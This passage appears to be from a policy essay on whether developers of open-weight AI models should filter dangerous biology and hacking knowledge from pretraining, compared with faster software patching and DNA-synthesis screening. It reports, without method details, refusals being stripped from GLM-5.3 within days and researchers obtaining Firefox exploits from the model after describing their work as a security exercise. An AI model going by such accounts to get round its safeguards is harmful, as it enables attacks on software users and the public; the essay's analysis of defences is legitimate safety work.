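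It is also unclear how far one incident generalises. The Next Web reports that Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, believes systems that stop one attack can stop millions more, and that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated. Still, the objection is strong in computer security, where many people defend systems and need to know how attacks work. It is weaker in biology because far fewer people need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, and those who do can supply the relevant papers in the prompt.

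### Why supporters of removal do not want to wait

Scott Alexander proposes in Astral Codex Ten that people who worry about open weights should wait for a small disaster before campaigning for restrictions. He expects governments to ignore warnings before the disaster and to react strongly, perhaps too strongly, after it. He argues that AI will make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that a minor attack at the earlier stage would be enough to bring restrictions. He thinks campaigning sooner would use up goodwill and probably fail.

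Alexander raises the best counterargument himself. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the two stages. If people attempt *a* attacks a year and the interval lasts *T* years, the probability of no warning is e^(−*aT*). For an interval of one year, that is 61% with one attempt every two years and 2% with four attempts a year. He expects AI to increase the number of attempts as well as their effectiveness, and thinks hacking alone would attract enough attention. He may be right, but a wave of hacking would not necessarily lead developers to filter biology data.

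A more basic problem is that restrictions imposed after a disaster come too late for every model already released. Refusals offer little protection in the meantime. Several people published versions of GLM-5.3 without refusals within days of its release, as *GLM-5.3* recounts. Anthropic's researchers made their own version on the first attempt, for about $4,400. Their edit cut the refusal rate from over 90% to between 2% and 12%, depending on the test, with almost no loss of ability.

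Filtering has to come earlier still. AISI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reaches a similar figure for GLM-5.3 with a different index. A dangerous skill in a closed model therefore gives developers of open models about half a year's notice. That is uncomfortably short for filtering, though Alexander finds the lag reassuring because it gives society time to prepare. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by June Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which has the same base model as GLM-5.3. A developer who decided to filter after the April announcement would have had at most two months to build the filter and pretrain the model again.

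Developers can still limit a model's hacking ability after pretraining, because much of that skill comes from post-training. They have less chance to do this with biology, because unlearning has so far mostly hidden what a model learned in pretraining rather than removed it.

The research is also slow. More than a year after *Deep Ignorance* appeared, nobody outside the companies knows whether filtering would work on a model hundreds of times larger that reasons well. Finding out takes at least one more large training run, followed by months of attacks on the resulting model. If governments or companies want an answer by the time a first small disaster happens, somebody has to pay for those experiments beforehand. This is a good argument even for people who think the danger is small, because it supports funding an experiment rather than filtering every model.

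On the other hand, early work may be wasted. Techniques that succeed on today's models may not suit later ones, and O'Brien himself now expects aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve. Developers who invest early could end up with a lower-quality model and a false sense of security. These risks favour experiments and filters that take few resources to apply over a commitment to remove knowledge of whole sciences from every open model.

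### One unfiltered release

Critics also object that removal is useless unless everybody does it. An attacker can pick any model, so what matters is the most capable one available. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the abilities of the public models at some dangerous task, the attacker gets

max(*c*₁, *c*₂, …, *c*ₙ).

Lowering *c*₁ reduces the best score available to an attacker only if *c*₁ is the highest, and then only down to the level of the second highest. For example, Moonshot's removal took 9.5 points off Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 90.5%, but DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also public, scored 85.7% on the same test. The best score available to an attacker therefore fell by only 4.8 points.

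Rivals also catch up quickly, so a developer who holds back a skill should expect somebody else to publish it before long. Moonshot released Kimi 2.5 in late January 2026. In an independent evaluation described by Lawfare, the model was competitive on structured security tasks with closed models released one to two months earlier, though it was not as good at finding and exploiting flaws.

The objection is right about abilities that the public already has. If an unfiltered open model can do something, a new model that cannot do it protects almost nobody, because the unfiltered one will remain available. Removal can only make a difference to abilities that no public model has yet. The few companies whose next model would otherwise be more capable than any public model should therefore pay for removal, and developers whose models trail the others need not.

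A temporary gap can still be useful. Anthropic's restriction on Mythos Preview held for less than five months before GLM-5.3 arrived, and in that time defenders found thousands of flaws. A similar delay among open models would give defenders more time. It would help less in biology, where preparing a vaccine or stockpiling protective equipment can take years, but coordination may be easier there than in hacking. Only a handful of companies publish weights near the frontier, and they lose few customers by filtering out dangerous biology. Hacking draws on the same skills that make a good programming agent, which each company has a strong commercial reason to keep.

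The weakest-link argument would excuse every developer, because each could point to the others. It would also apply to most other defences. DNA companies that check their orders compete with others that don't, yet few people conclude that checking is pointless.

### Faster patching and DNA screening

Even if removal helps, another defence may help more, and in computer security the obvious candidate is faster patching. When the makers of Firefox fix a flaw, the corrected code becomes public before most users receive the update. During this interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw and attack people still using the old version.

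Ament and colleagues tested whether GLM-5.3 could compromise Firefox, giving it up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It compromised all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Preparing the experiment cost over $100,000 in total, and a similar amount spent on Google Chrome produced no successful attack.

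They recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can deliver them to users, and deliver them sooner. These changes protect people against attackers using any model, open or closed, or no model at all. Removal affects only the users of one model, and Moonshot's attempt had a small effect even on them. For hacking, faster patching is therefore probably a better use of additional money than removal. The experiment also shows the value of looking for flaws before attackers do. The attacks on the most recent versions depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Ament and colleagues reported to Mozilla. Mozilla fixed it on October 27.

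Patching has limits that money will not quickly overcome. Maintainers must check that a fix does not break other things, and some owners never install it. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit without speeding up defence as much, although automatic patching may eventually correct this. Flaws can also become public before they are patched. Mowshowitz recounts that the maintainers of PHP had planned to distribute their fix before announcing the flaw, but the news came out more than six hours early.

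In biology, the closest equivalent is DNA-synthesis screening. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check whether a requested sequence resembles part of a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. These checks happen when someone orders the physical DNA, so they apply regardless of whether the customer learned from a filtered model, an unfiltered one or a textbook. Screening could be much better. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

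Screening and removal act on different steps, so they can add to each other, but each is worth less when the other works well. If removal stops a share *r* of attempts and screening independently stops a share *s*, the share that gets through is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *s*).

Suppose removal would stop half of all attempts. Without screening, it lowers the share that gets through from 100% to 50%. If screening already stops 90%, removal lowers the share from 10% to 5%. That still halves the remaining danger, but it prevents a tenth as many attacks with the same drawbacks. As long as screening misses as much as it did in the MIT test, removal can prevent more attacks. Some attackers might also avoid screening by making their own DNA or finding a company that does not check, which is another reason to have both.

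These comparisons matter most to governments and foundations, which can choose what to fund. But model developers such as Moonshot and OpenAI will not give the money they save by not filtering to browser makers or DNA companies. They are choosing between a filter and a slightly better or cheaper model. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering out dangerous biology had little effect on quality or cost, though nobody has measured this on a large commercial model.
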